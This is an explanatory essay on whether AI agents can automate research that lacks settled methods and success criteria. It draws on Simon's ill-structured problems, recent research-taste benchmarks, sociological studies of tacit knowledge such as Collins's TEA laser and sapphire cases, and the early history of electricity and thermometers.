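# Can research without settled methods or success criteria be automated?

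## What it means for research to lack settled methods and success criteria

In open-ended research, nobody has fixed the question, the method or the test of success in advance. A chemist who measures the boiling point of a new compound knows what to do and how to tell whether it worked. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system understands anything must first decide what would count as understanding, and colleagues may reject the answer because they reject the definition.

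Language models made it a practical question whether machines can take over open-ended work. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can write prose and code. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine and a computer to run programs on, over many steps without a person directing each one. Kanke (2026) points out in *rTaste* that agents can now carry out much of the workflow of empirical research, from searching the literature to writing the report. Kanke also cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. The work that companies hand over seems to differ from the work they keep partly in how easily anyone can check the result.

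### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The usual vocabulary for describing such research comes from Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses his spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear evaluation criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

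Fuzziness alone need not make a task hard to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down the rule they use to recognize a bus in a photograph, yet people recognize buses very well. Bowkis and colleagues therefore reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves traveled. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Asking more experts helps when their errors differ, but if they all err in the same direction, it only makes the mistake look better supported.

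Real work mixes the crisp and the fuzzy. When an agent writes a new program for an experiment, the task is crisp in that the program runs or fails, but the agent also decides what to plot and which patterns to flag as interesting. A reader made this point in a comment on Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved*, and concluded that nobody can isolate the fuzzy part of a project and check it separately, because it is present throughout.

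### Simon's ill-structured problems

Computer scientists were arguing about a similar distinction fifty years earlier. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The next three are that the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between; the possible moves; and whatever it may learn along the way. The fifth is that, if the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's model of the world predicts the effects of its actions with complete accuracy. The sixth is that all of this takes only a practical amount of computing. A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these features.

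Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At the start there is no definite test of a good design, and nobody could list the possible designs in advance, since the architect might think of a geodesic dome or of building in ice. The architect proceeds by dividing the house into a floor plan and a structure, dividing the structure into supports, roofing and utilities, and recalling the requirements for each part. At any given moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, even though the design problem as a whole is ill structured. Simon acknowledged that with this approach a late decision can undo an early one without anyone noticing, and that some requirements never come to mind.

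He concluded from this that no real boundary separates the two sorts of problem, and that AI would need no new kind of process to deal with ill-structured ones. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed the claim after four decades of further research and upheld it, with the qualification that the principles common to all problems apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

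In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) later extended the argument to science, claiming that formulating problems, designing experiments, finding laws in data and explaining them all use the same processes as choosing a chess move. His evidence was a set of programs that reproduced historical discoveries from roughly the starting conditions their discoverers had. The programs are good evidence that search can reach such results, but weaker evidence about open-ended research, because Simon could check their output against answers that were already known. The architect has a similar advantage, having learned from the profession what houses need, but a researcher in a young field may have no such knowledge to draw on.

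The two vocabularies overlap only partly. Simon's first mark is close to the definition of a crisp task, but his other five concern how a solution is found, not how it is tested. Proving a hard theorem can therefore be both crisp and ill structured, because a program can check the finished proof even though nobody could have listed beforehand the ideas it would need. An agent facing such a problem can at least try many things and learn which of them worked.

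### What researchers share, and what they cannot say

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the shared examples, methods and standards that researchers in a field use to recognize good problems and good solutions. A field that does not yet have these is pre-paradigmatic. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words or rules, and perhaps cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it, and the sociologist Harry Collins studied it in laboratories.

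Research taste is judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, before the outcome is known, and about what results mean. Definitions differ somewhat in scope. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read, while Kanke limits the term to judging which experiments are worth running. Two studies of "taste" may well have measured different things.

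### Two projects, step by step

A research project involves choosing a question, framing it so that it can be answered, designing experiments, running them, judging when the evidence is sufficient, and deciding what it means. Researchers go back and forth among these steps, but separating them helps show where the difficulty lies. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research more coarsely into implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments) and taste, which covers most of the rest.

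One research project might be to raise a model's score on a fixed test. For example, PostTrainBench, a benchmark surveyed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gives an agent a fixed amount of time to train a small language model further, and a program then scores the model on question answering. Another project might be to find out what it would take for a language model to hold a belief.

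In the first project somebody else has already chosen the question, while in the second a researcher has to see that belief is worth asking about. One reason to think it is comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), who observe in *TASTE* that detecting deception in a model depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to it accurately. The researcher must still decide whether to begin with beliefs or with intentions, or to look for signs of deception that need neither. Simon's account of his own career shows that a researcher's choice of question may have little to do with a set task. As a student in 1935 he looked into how Milwaukee divided its playground money between maintenance and activity leaders. He noticed that nobody was comparing what the next dollar would achieve in each use, as his economics courses said they should, and he could not see how anyone would. He then spent fifty-two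 years studying how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice.

The two projects differ most in framing. A fixed test defines the problem it measures, but there are several ways to frame the question of whether language models have beliefs, and they disagree about where to look. The shortest argument, which *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out, is that a model that can name the capital of France knows it, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so the model has beliefs. But the same paper notes that an internal state can represent something without being a belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) looks at whether a model's answers stay the same when someone rewords the question, and whether changing one belief also changes those that follow from it and leaves the others alone. Economists elicit a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model cannot collect its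 winnings, so the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), search the model's internal activity for something that marks sentences as true or false. They require it to be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and require the model to use it in producing its output. They call the field pre-paradigmatic, because its research groups solve particular engineering problems without a shared understanding of the goal.

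*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) goes back to behavior, including hypothetical bets. Smolin and Wilder give a model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases, in settings that range from screening for kidney disease to Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. They infer a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the other answers.

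Both projects require skill in designing experiments. Someone who wants a higher score must choose training data and settings from a vast range, but can try one choice, check the score and try another. Smolin and Wilder had no score they could use to check whether their design was right. They had to limit the mathematical relation between the inferred number and the answers, because a flexible enough relation would let one number reproduce any behavior, coherent or not. Herrmann and Levinstein's approach needs a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting some other property that correlates with truth.

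Running the experiments is much the same in both cases. Sending thousands of prompts to a model and fitting a curve to the replies is ordinary programming, and a competent agent can do it without any view on what belief is.

Another difficulty is knowing when to stop. In PostTrainBench, work ends when the time runs out. Smolin and Wilder found that, for highly capable models, the inferred number predicted the order of held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also tried a more complicated model with two numbers instead of one, but it predicted no better. There is no agreed threshold for deciding whether these results are good enough, and a researcher who thinks that beliefs are internal states would ask for a different experiment however accurate the predictions became.

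People can agree that a score has risen even if they doubt that the test measures anything important. Philosophers, however, disagree about what the belief results mean. On the interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If that view is correct, Smolin and Wilder have gone a long way toward showing that some models have beliefs. A skeptic could accept every number in the paper and still deny that models believe anything. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is correct and conclude only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models. They also leave open whether the belief would belong to the underlying model, to one running instance of it or to a persona it adopts.

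Someone could make the second project more like the first by declaring Smolin and Wilder's predictive accuracy to be the measure of belief and telling an agent to raise it. Researchers make such conversions all the time, often with good results. Leike lists several areas of alignment research where researchers have made progress measurable, and suggests writing and refining detailed grading rubrics for others. Simon thought that nearly all well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that someone has prepared for a solver. But whoever prepares the problem has already made the contestable decisions, so an agent's later success is evidence of how well it solves the prepared problem.

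### Four things "automated" can mean

People who say that AI has meaningfully automated research, or soon will, may have any of four situations in mind:

- Agents carry out a plan that a human has made.
- Agents propose questions or experiments, and humans choose among them.
- Agents run a whole project, and specialists accept the result by the standards they apply to each other.
- Agents set the agenda and the standards of a field, and so decide what is worth asking and what counts as an answer.

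Agents that only carry out human plans could already change research a great deal. Leike argues that alignment researchers would get far more done if agents did all the engineering, even if the agents' taste did not improve, because decisions that call for taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. These decisions do take little time, but they matter more than that suggests because, as Baig and colleagues note, a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources.

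Letting agents set the research agenda is a much larger step. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a late stage of automation in which agents invent new research paradigms and the metrics that go with them, while humans act rather like a funding body that reviews the output of its grants. The humans could still veto work, but it would be framed in concepts they had not chosen and might not fully understand.

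Some experiments fall between the four. In TasteVal, a model designs a series of experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next, while a separate coding agent does the programming. This is more than following a plan, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring code, so a model could excel at it without choosing a research question.

### The missing score

Testing whether agents can do open-ended research requires a way to score their work. If a program or an undisputed answer key could score it, the task would be crisp rather than open-ended. Every study of the subject therefore scores agents on a substitute criterion. The results can be informative, but their value as evidence of research ability depends on how well the criterion reflects that ability.

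Expert agreement can stand in for a settled success criterion. Baig and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, had them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that human researchers agree with the chosen answers on these pairs 77 percent of the time. The filtering gives the benchmark a usable answer key, but it drops many of the disputed cases, where judgment matters most. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, instead use the next step that a paper's authors recommended. They pair it with a plausible alternative from a similar paper and record which one a model prefers, without treating the authors' choice as objectively correct.

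Other researchers wait for events to happen, or use events that the model cannot have seen. Zhong and colleagues compare models' ideas with what human research communities went on to pursue. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses pairs of ideas whose scores can be compared on public leaderboards, which is a solid criterion wherever a leaderboard exists. Citation counts are the obvious alternative, but Trehan and Chopra object that they take years to build up and reflect authors' visibility and journals' prestige more than the quality of the work.

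The remaining common choice is to have specialists grade the work. Conference peer review provides such grades easily but inconsistently. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation, which gives an agent the question of an unpublished paper and asks that paper's authors to grade what the agent produces. These graders know the question well, but they also know that a machine wrote the answer, and they may favor their own approach. Because such grading takes experts days, the study covers only two papers. Kanke instead had three language models audit more than 400 small experiments. That sample is much larger, but how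 far the models' audits can be trusted remains an open question.

A physicist who doubted the aether in 1880 would have done badly on nearly all of these criteria. Most experts would have disagreed, the field's next papers went in another direction, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked what carried light, if not the aether. Later events did justify the doubt, but not until 1905.

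## Studies of tacit knowledge in science

If experts could write down how they recognize a promising question or a suspicious result, a machine could follow their instructions. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known reason for doubting that they can. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that people know things they cannot tell, and that skills show this most clearly. Someone can know how to ride a bicycle or swim without being able to explain how they stay upright or afloat. His later book *The Tacit Dimension* adds the example of a familiar face, which most people can pick out among a thousand others, usually without knowing how.

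Polanyi worked out a rule for cycling. A rider tipping to one side by an angle α should steer toward that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Riders roughly follow this rule without having heard of it, and a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off.

He also held that no knowledge can be wholly explicit, because using any statement takes skill. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) illustrates the point with algebra. A teacher can show a pupil how to solve equations ("change side, change sign"), but the pupil must already know that x means the same in chalk as in print, and that a capital X sometimes means something else. An attempt to list all such conventions ends up as a list of past uses of x, which does not determine how to read x in a new case. This is a persuasive account of how people learn, but applied to machines it would imply that computers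 cannot solve equations, which they do well.

Polanyi thought research also depends on tacit knowledge. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he counted hunches, informed guesses and imaginings as part of exploration, and thought researchers could not necessarily put them into propositions. Sociologists later went into laboratories to see how much scientific work depends on such knowledge.

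### Copying a laser

Most of Collins's 1974 paper is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half of that. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He toured them and interviewed their staff, then visited the North American laboratories where the technique came from.

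Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. He twice heard of people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

Even visits often failed at first, because the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand why the lasers worked. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode,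 perhaps without knowing why that mattered.

Visitors could also pick up requirements that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to machine them that exactly never managed it. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

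Competition explains part of the pattern. Scientists let visitors look around their laboratories but volunteered little, and one admitted to telling the truth "but not the whole truth". The finding therefore reflects deliberate withholding as well as knowledge that people could not put into words. Collins also warned that the case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and experimental. The case also had an obvious test of success, since the laser either worked or did not.

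### Measuring sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports a case with a much longer delay. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its ringing fades after it is struck. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but Western laboratories that tried to repeat the measurement got far lower figures.

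In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it. When they wrote to him about their difficulties, he checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, because they had watched him work. On his next visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q of more than 100 million, and one of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

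Some of what the Glasgow physicists had learned was ordinary technique. Checkhov hung his crystals on much shorter threads than they did, and for trial runs he pumped out the air for only half as long. He used fine silk thread, greased with lard or by running it behind his ear, and they learned to judge by eye whether it had enough grease. They also learned patience. They had tended to accept a reading if they got it several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov kept making tiny changes for days before he believed one.

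Collins suggested that papers should report how many attempts it first took to get a result and how many it still takes. A scientist trying to repeat the result who knows that success normally takes weeks has less reason to give up after one week, or to suspect that the original laboratory made a mistake.

### Designing nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again, they argued, would have to repeat much of the work of inventing them.

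The study of nuclear weapons design in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. Designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but they regarded a prediction within 25 percent of the measured yield as pretty good. Test explosions destroyed the closest instruments, so designers learned the overall result but little about what had happened inside the weapon, and several different calculations could fit the same test. They relied on judgment for questions that the programs and tests could not settle. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had perhaps fifty to seventy good ones. One of them tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up.

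MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these people had a motive to say so, since some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear testing. They were also working on sophisticated weapons, which have smaller margins for error than simpler designs.

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union then took four years to copy the American design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, even though a spy, Klaus Fuchs, had supplied a detailed description.

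The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also had to build an atomic industry in a country that the war had devastated. The copying also worked without visits or exchanges of staff. The first tests by other countries seem to have succeeded too, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they added that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Personal contact seems to save much time, but a well-funded group can manage without it.

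### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins came to think that his early papers had treated different kinds of tacit knowledge as one. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides it into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't, because somebody is keeping it secret or does not realize that another person needs to hear it. The position of the capacitor is an example, which physicists could write down once they understood the problem. A system trained on text can acquire such knowledge as soon as somebody publishes it. But a developing science keeps producing more of it, as Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, so a model that learns only from publications will always be somewhat behind the laboratories.

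Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as balancing on a bicycle does. Collins believes that science can explain it in principle. Riders cannot apply Polanyi's rule mainly because they fall too fast, and on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, they might have time. Text conveys little somatic knowledge, and reading about silk and lard will not give a model the Glasgow physicists' skill at judging grease. However, a machine need not work as a person does, and a robot with good sensors could balance by calculation. Somatic knowledge matters a good deal in a chemistry laboratory but very little in research that people do entirely on computers.

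Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals have it only by taking part in the group's life. Knowledge Problem (2010), an economics blog, quotes two of Collins's examples. A cyclist needs this knowledge to ride in traffic, and a language keeps changing with how its speakers use it. A third example is the master baker. Machines can do much of the baking, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what people accept. Collins says that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", which leaves open the possibility that someone will explain it one day.

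Whether a system trained on text could acquire collective knowledge is much harder to settle, and Collins's own example, language, now poses a problem for his view. In the sapphire paper he wrote that people can pass on abilities such as forming acceptable phrases only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models now write fluently without having grown up among speakers. Collins could answer that they get their language from the people who wrote their training text, and would drift out of date if the supply of new text stopped. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying machines cannot acquire the ability at all.

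### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor named the argument that tacit knowledge blocks automation "Polanyi's paradox". A programmer has to state the steps of a task to make a computer do it. People cannot state the steps of many things they do easily, so nobody can program a computer to do them, however fast the computer is. This explains rather well why computers took over payroll calculations decades before they could recognize a cat.

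No one has to state the steps for a language model, but a version of the argument still applies. In a chapter on tacit knowledge in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025) observe that these models rely on language, and therefore on people's ability to put what they know into words.

One reply is that machine learning can acquire from examples what nobody can state. Polanyi's example was recognizing a face, which software now learns to do from photographs without anyone explaining how. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning that they contain implicit rules that causally affect their behavior. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes in its survey of the debate that Davies himself denied that neural networks have such knowledge.

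The reply defeats the paradox in its original form. How far it applies to research depends on whether there are enough examples and whether anything identifies the good ones. Marginal Revolution's *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?* (2023) lists things that people in a field know but seldom publish, such as why they no longer take certain papers seriously, or what sort of result would change their minds. Some of this knowledge must leave traces. If researchers stop citing a method, a model might infer that they have lost faith in it. Several experiments, covered later, measure how closely models' judgments match those of experts.

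Another reply is that much tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, so people could record it. The laser and sapphire studies suggest that this is harder than it sounds, because people writing instructions cannot know which details a stranger will get wrong. A later article on the TEA laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that wanted to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. In the sapphire case, the Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book about their measurements. The book also showed a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily take the diagram to be schematic.

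Recording everything and sorting it out afterwards may work better. Much computational research already leaves such a record in old versions of code, logs of failed runs and messages between colleagues. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) uses language models to find tacit knowledge inside organizations. Collins and Thorne agree that models that could listen to speech might master more of what scientists know, but they think this would be dangerous because scientists decide who takes part in their discussions, and nobody would have the same control over what the models heard. The danger seems smaller if a laboratory records only its own meetings.

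Finally, agents could acquire skills by running experiments themselves, without an expert to learn from. The field studies support this reply more than their reputation suggests. The inventors of the TEA laser had nobody to copy and worked by trial and error, despite being told that the principle could not work. An Australian group reported in 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian sapphire results, using a tungsten wire. Checkhov's preference for silk thread came from his group's own trial and error.

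Anyone who learns in this way needs a reason to persist. A physicist told Collins that building a helium-neon laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Agents may have an advantage over people here, at least where experiments are cheap, because they can make many more failed attempts. But they also need to know whether they are making progress. In the sapphire experiments, nearly every mistake lowered the reading, so a higher number almost always meant a better measurement. An agent could have used the reading to guide its attempts for as long as the crystals lasted.

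### Membership of a community

Collins does not think these replies apply to collective tacit knowledge. In 1990 he argued that expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists stated, could not contain knowledge embedded in social practice. In 2018 he made a similar argument about deep learning, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* recounts. He and Thorne now extend the argument to language models and to how scientists decide what to take seriously.

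Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper that Collins sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. The paper, by a physics professor, argued that the standard type of detector could not detect gravitational waves. One of the physicists conceded that the professor knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all decided not to study it further. They had never heard of the professor or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and attacks on relativity seemed to them long out of date. Collins and Thorne believe that physicists learn to make such judgments largely through conversation in small groups of people who trust each other, and those conversations do not include language models.

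Some of these reasons look easy for a machine to apply. A program can look up an author's record or a journal's pattern of citations, and Collins and Thorne admit that a model might happen upon similar criteria from written sources alone. They object that such a statistical rule would reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists sometimes briefly consider one, especially if it comes from someone they respect. This is a fair objection to simple statistical rules, but it is less clear that the physicists do much better. They knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, and Collins did not measure how often such decisions turn out to be right.

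In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also tested 20 language models on a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to show a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. The variant sets the game among the few survivors of an apocalypse. All the models advised switching, but all ten people whose answers the researchers counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne conclude that models do well only on problems that people have already written about.

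One trick question is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the models tested are now out of date. Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass, but they would attribute the improvement to people having discussed the puzzle, so only success on problems that nobody has discussed could count against their conclusion.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment more directly related to science. The researchers customized language models to prioritize fringe physics papers, compared the models' answers with those of experts, and found that the papers influenced them easily. This is worrying for members of the public who rely on a model that someone else has set up. The experiment provides little evidence about whether an ordinary model can recognize a fringe paper, because the researchers had told these models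 to favor such papers.

Becoming a member of a community is a demanding standard for people too. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and could understand their field, but he thinks he lacked the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that they had before specializing. He and Thorne expect that a model listening in on the same group would lack it as well, though they can imagine training models in a more structured way. But they see no reason why machines should not contribute to what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so fully on procedures and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Collins's boundary is therefore close to the one between crisp and fuzzy tasks, although he bases it on how far a community has settled its disagreements.

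### Is tacit knowledge one thing?

Some critics doubt that a group's tacit knowledge exists in the way Collins describes. The philosopher Stephen Turner argued in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) that people who behave alike may have formed their habits in different ways, so similar behavior does not show that they share something hidden or that one of them passed it to another. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book on the subject, questioned whether knowledge can reside in society. If Turner is right, the prospects for automation improve, because a model would need to form habits that work about as well as a physicist's, but it could form them differently.

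The definitions also vary. Polanyi wrote about personal knowledge, while Collins says he studies how knowledge spreads and has no interest in individual insight. In the sapphire paper, Collins counts as tacit knowledge the tricks of the trade that people deliberately conceal, although these could be stated. Davies's definition concerns the internal structure of a single system and requires no community. A language model could therefore have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense but not in Collins's. To find out whether a machine can take over some part of research, it is more useful to ask what prevents it from acquiring a particular skill than whether that skill is tacit. The obstacle could be secrecy, a missing record, the lack of a body or the lack of feedback.

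### Skills that nobody has yet

The laboratories in these studies were mostly trying to acquire skills that others already had. A new field has few such skills to pass on. For example, a researcher who wants to establish whether language models have beliefs has no laboratory to visit where people already know how. If Kuhn was right that scientists learn what good work looks like from their field's shared examples, people in a young field also have few examples to learn from. The studies therefore give little reason to think that tacit knowledge puts machines at a special disadvantage in new fields, and human experts may have less of a head start there than in laser physics.

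Researchers in a new field would still have some tacit knowledge, because people bring skills with them from older fields. Los Alamos during the war is the nearest thing to a new field in these studies. Its physicists knew a great deal about atomic nuclei, but to make a plutonium bomb they had to understand how a sphere of metal behaves when explosives crush it from all sides. According to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, their early work on this was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple intuitive ideas that helped came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with extensive experience of fluid dynamics. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, who was good at handling very small samples.

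Researchers at Los Alamos knew what they were trying to achieve, but scientists who disagree about what a correct result would be face what Collins calls the experimenters' regress. Scientists normally judge whether an experiment was done competently by whether its result falls in the right range. If that range is in dispute, they cannot decide which experiments were competent until they have decided what the result should be, which is what they were using the experiments to find out. The Glasgow group largely avoided this problem because a high Q for sapphire contradicted no accepted theory. Early claims to have detected large amounts of gravitational radiation, however, conflicted with what most physicists believed about the universe. A visitor could have learned to operate one of those detectors exactly as its owner did and still not have known whether it was detecting gravitational radiation.

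## How fields came to have methods and standards

Many fields have escaped the experimenters' regress. Their members once disagreed about what a correct result would look like, and now they mostly agree. Eighteenth-century research on electricity and the invention of the thermometer are two well-studied examples of how this can happen.

### Electricity before and after Franklin

Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views about the nature of electricity as there were important experimenters. Most of the experimenters read each other's work, but they disagreed about which effects were fundamental.

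Some early electrical researchers started from the fact that rubbed objects attract light ones. They explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Others considered attraction and repulsion equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through certain materials, but they had trouble explaining many attractions and repulsions.

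Kuhn thought that in a young science without a paradigm, every fact that might bear on the subject seems equally relevant, so people collect whatever is easy to find. Francis Bacon's notes on heat, for example, put the warmth of dung heaps next to heating by mixture, which turned out to be far more informative. Early writers on electricity almost never mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

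The change began when people who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. In the early 1740s, at least two investigators independently made the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge. Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have come up with it. Benjamin Franklin worked on explaining the jar almost from the start of his electrical research. He concluded that a charged jar holds no more fluid than an uncharged one, because one face of the glass has gained as much as the other has lost. Explaining the jar did more than anything else to win people over to his theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

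Electricians who accepted the theory could use it to decide which experiments were worth doing. They no longer had to defend their whole view of electricity in every book, so they increasingly wrote articles for colleagues who took the basics for granted. They also became better at recognizing disputes that did not matter. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one. Electricians soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and although they remained divided for many years, both sides went on working.

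A good result was now often a precise measurement of a quantity that mattered in the theory. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges, because the theory gave him reason to expect it to depend simply on distance. A program can find Coulomb's law in a table of distances and forces, but before Franklin people had little reason to make such a table.

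Not everyone converted. Franklin reported that Jean-Antoine Nollet, once the most influential electrical researcher in continental Europe, lived to be the last member of his school apart from one pupil.

*Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) reports that historians now regard Franklin's ideas as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. This weakens Kuhn's claim about how abruptly a field matures, but a gradual change would still have taken electricians from competing schools to shared measurements.

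### Fixed points for a thermometer

Electricians could see sparks and moving chaff, but the makers of the first thermometers had nothing to check their instruments against, because nobody had measured temperature before. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang told their story in a 2004 book, and NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* go through it chapter by chapter.

In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked thermometers by his own standard. A shared scale needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. By 1771 people had proposed more than twenty, including the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still.

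Early thermometer makers seemed to need a thermometer to check whether a fixed point was always at the same temperature. They began with their own sense of hot and cold, and with thermoscopes, glass tubes of liquid that showed changes in warmth but had no numbers. People trusted the thermoscope because it generally agreed with touch, and then used it to correct touch. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes an old experiment in which someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the other, but a thermoscope gives a single reading.

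Boiling water was an obvious choice for a fixed point, but the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on its boiling point, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained only part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water bubble before it truly boiled, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead. De Luc objected that steam could hardly have a steadier temperature than the water it came from.

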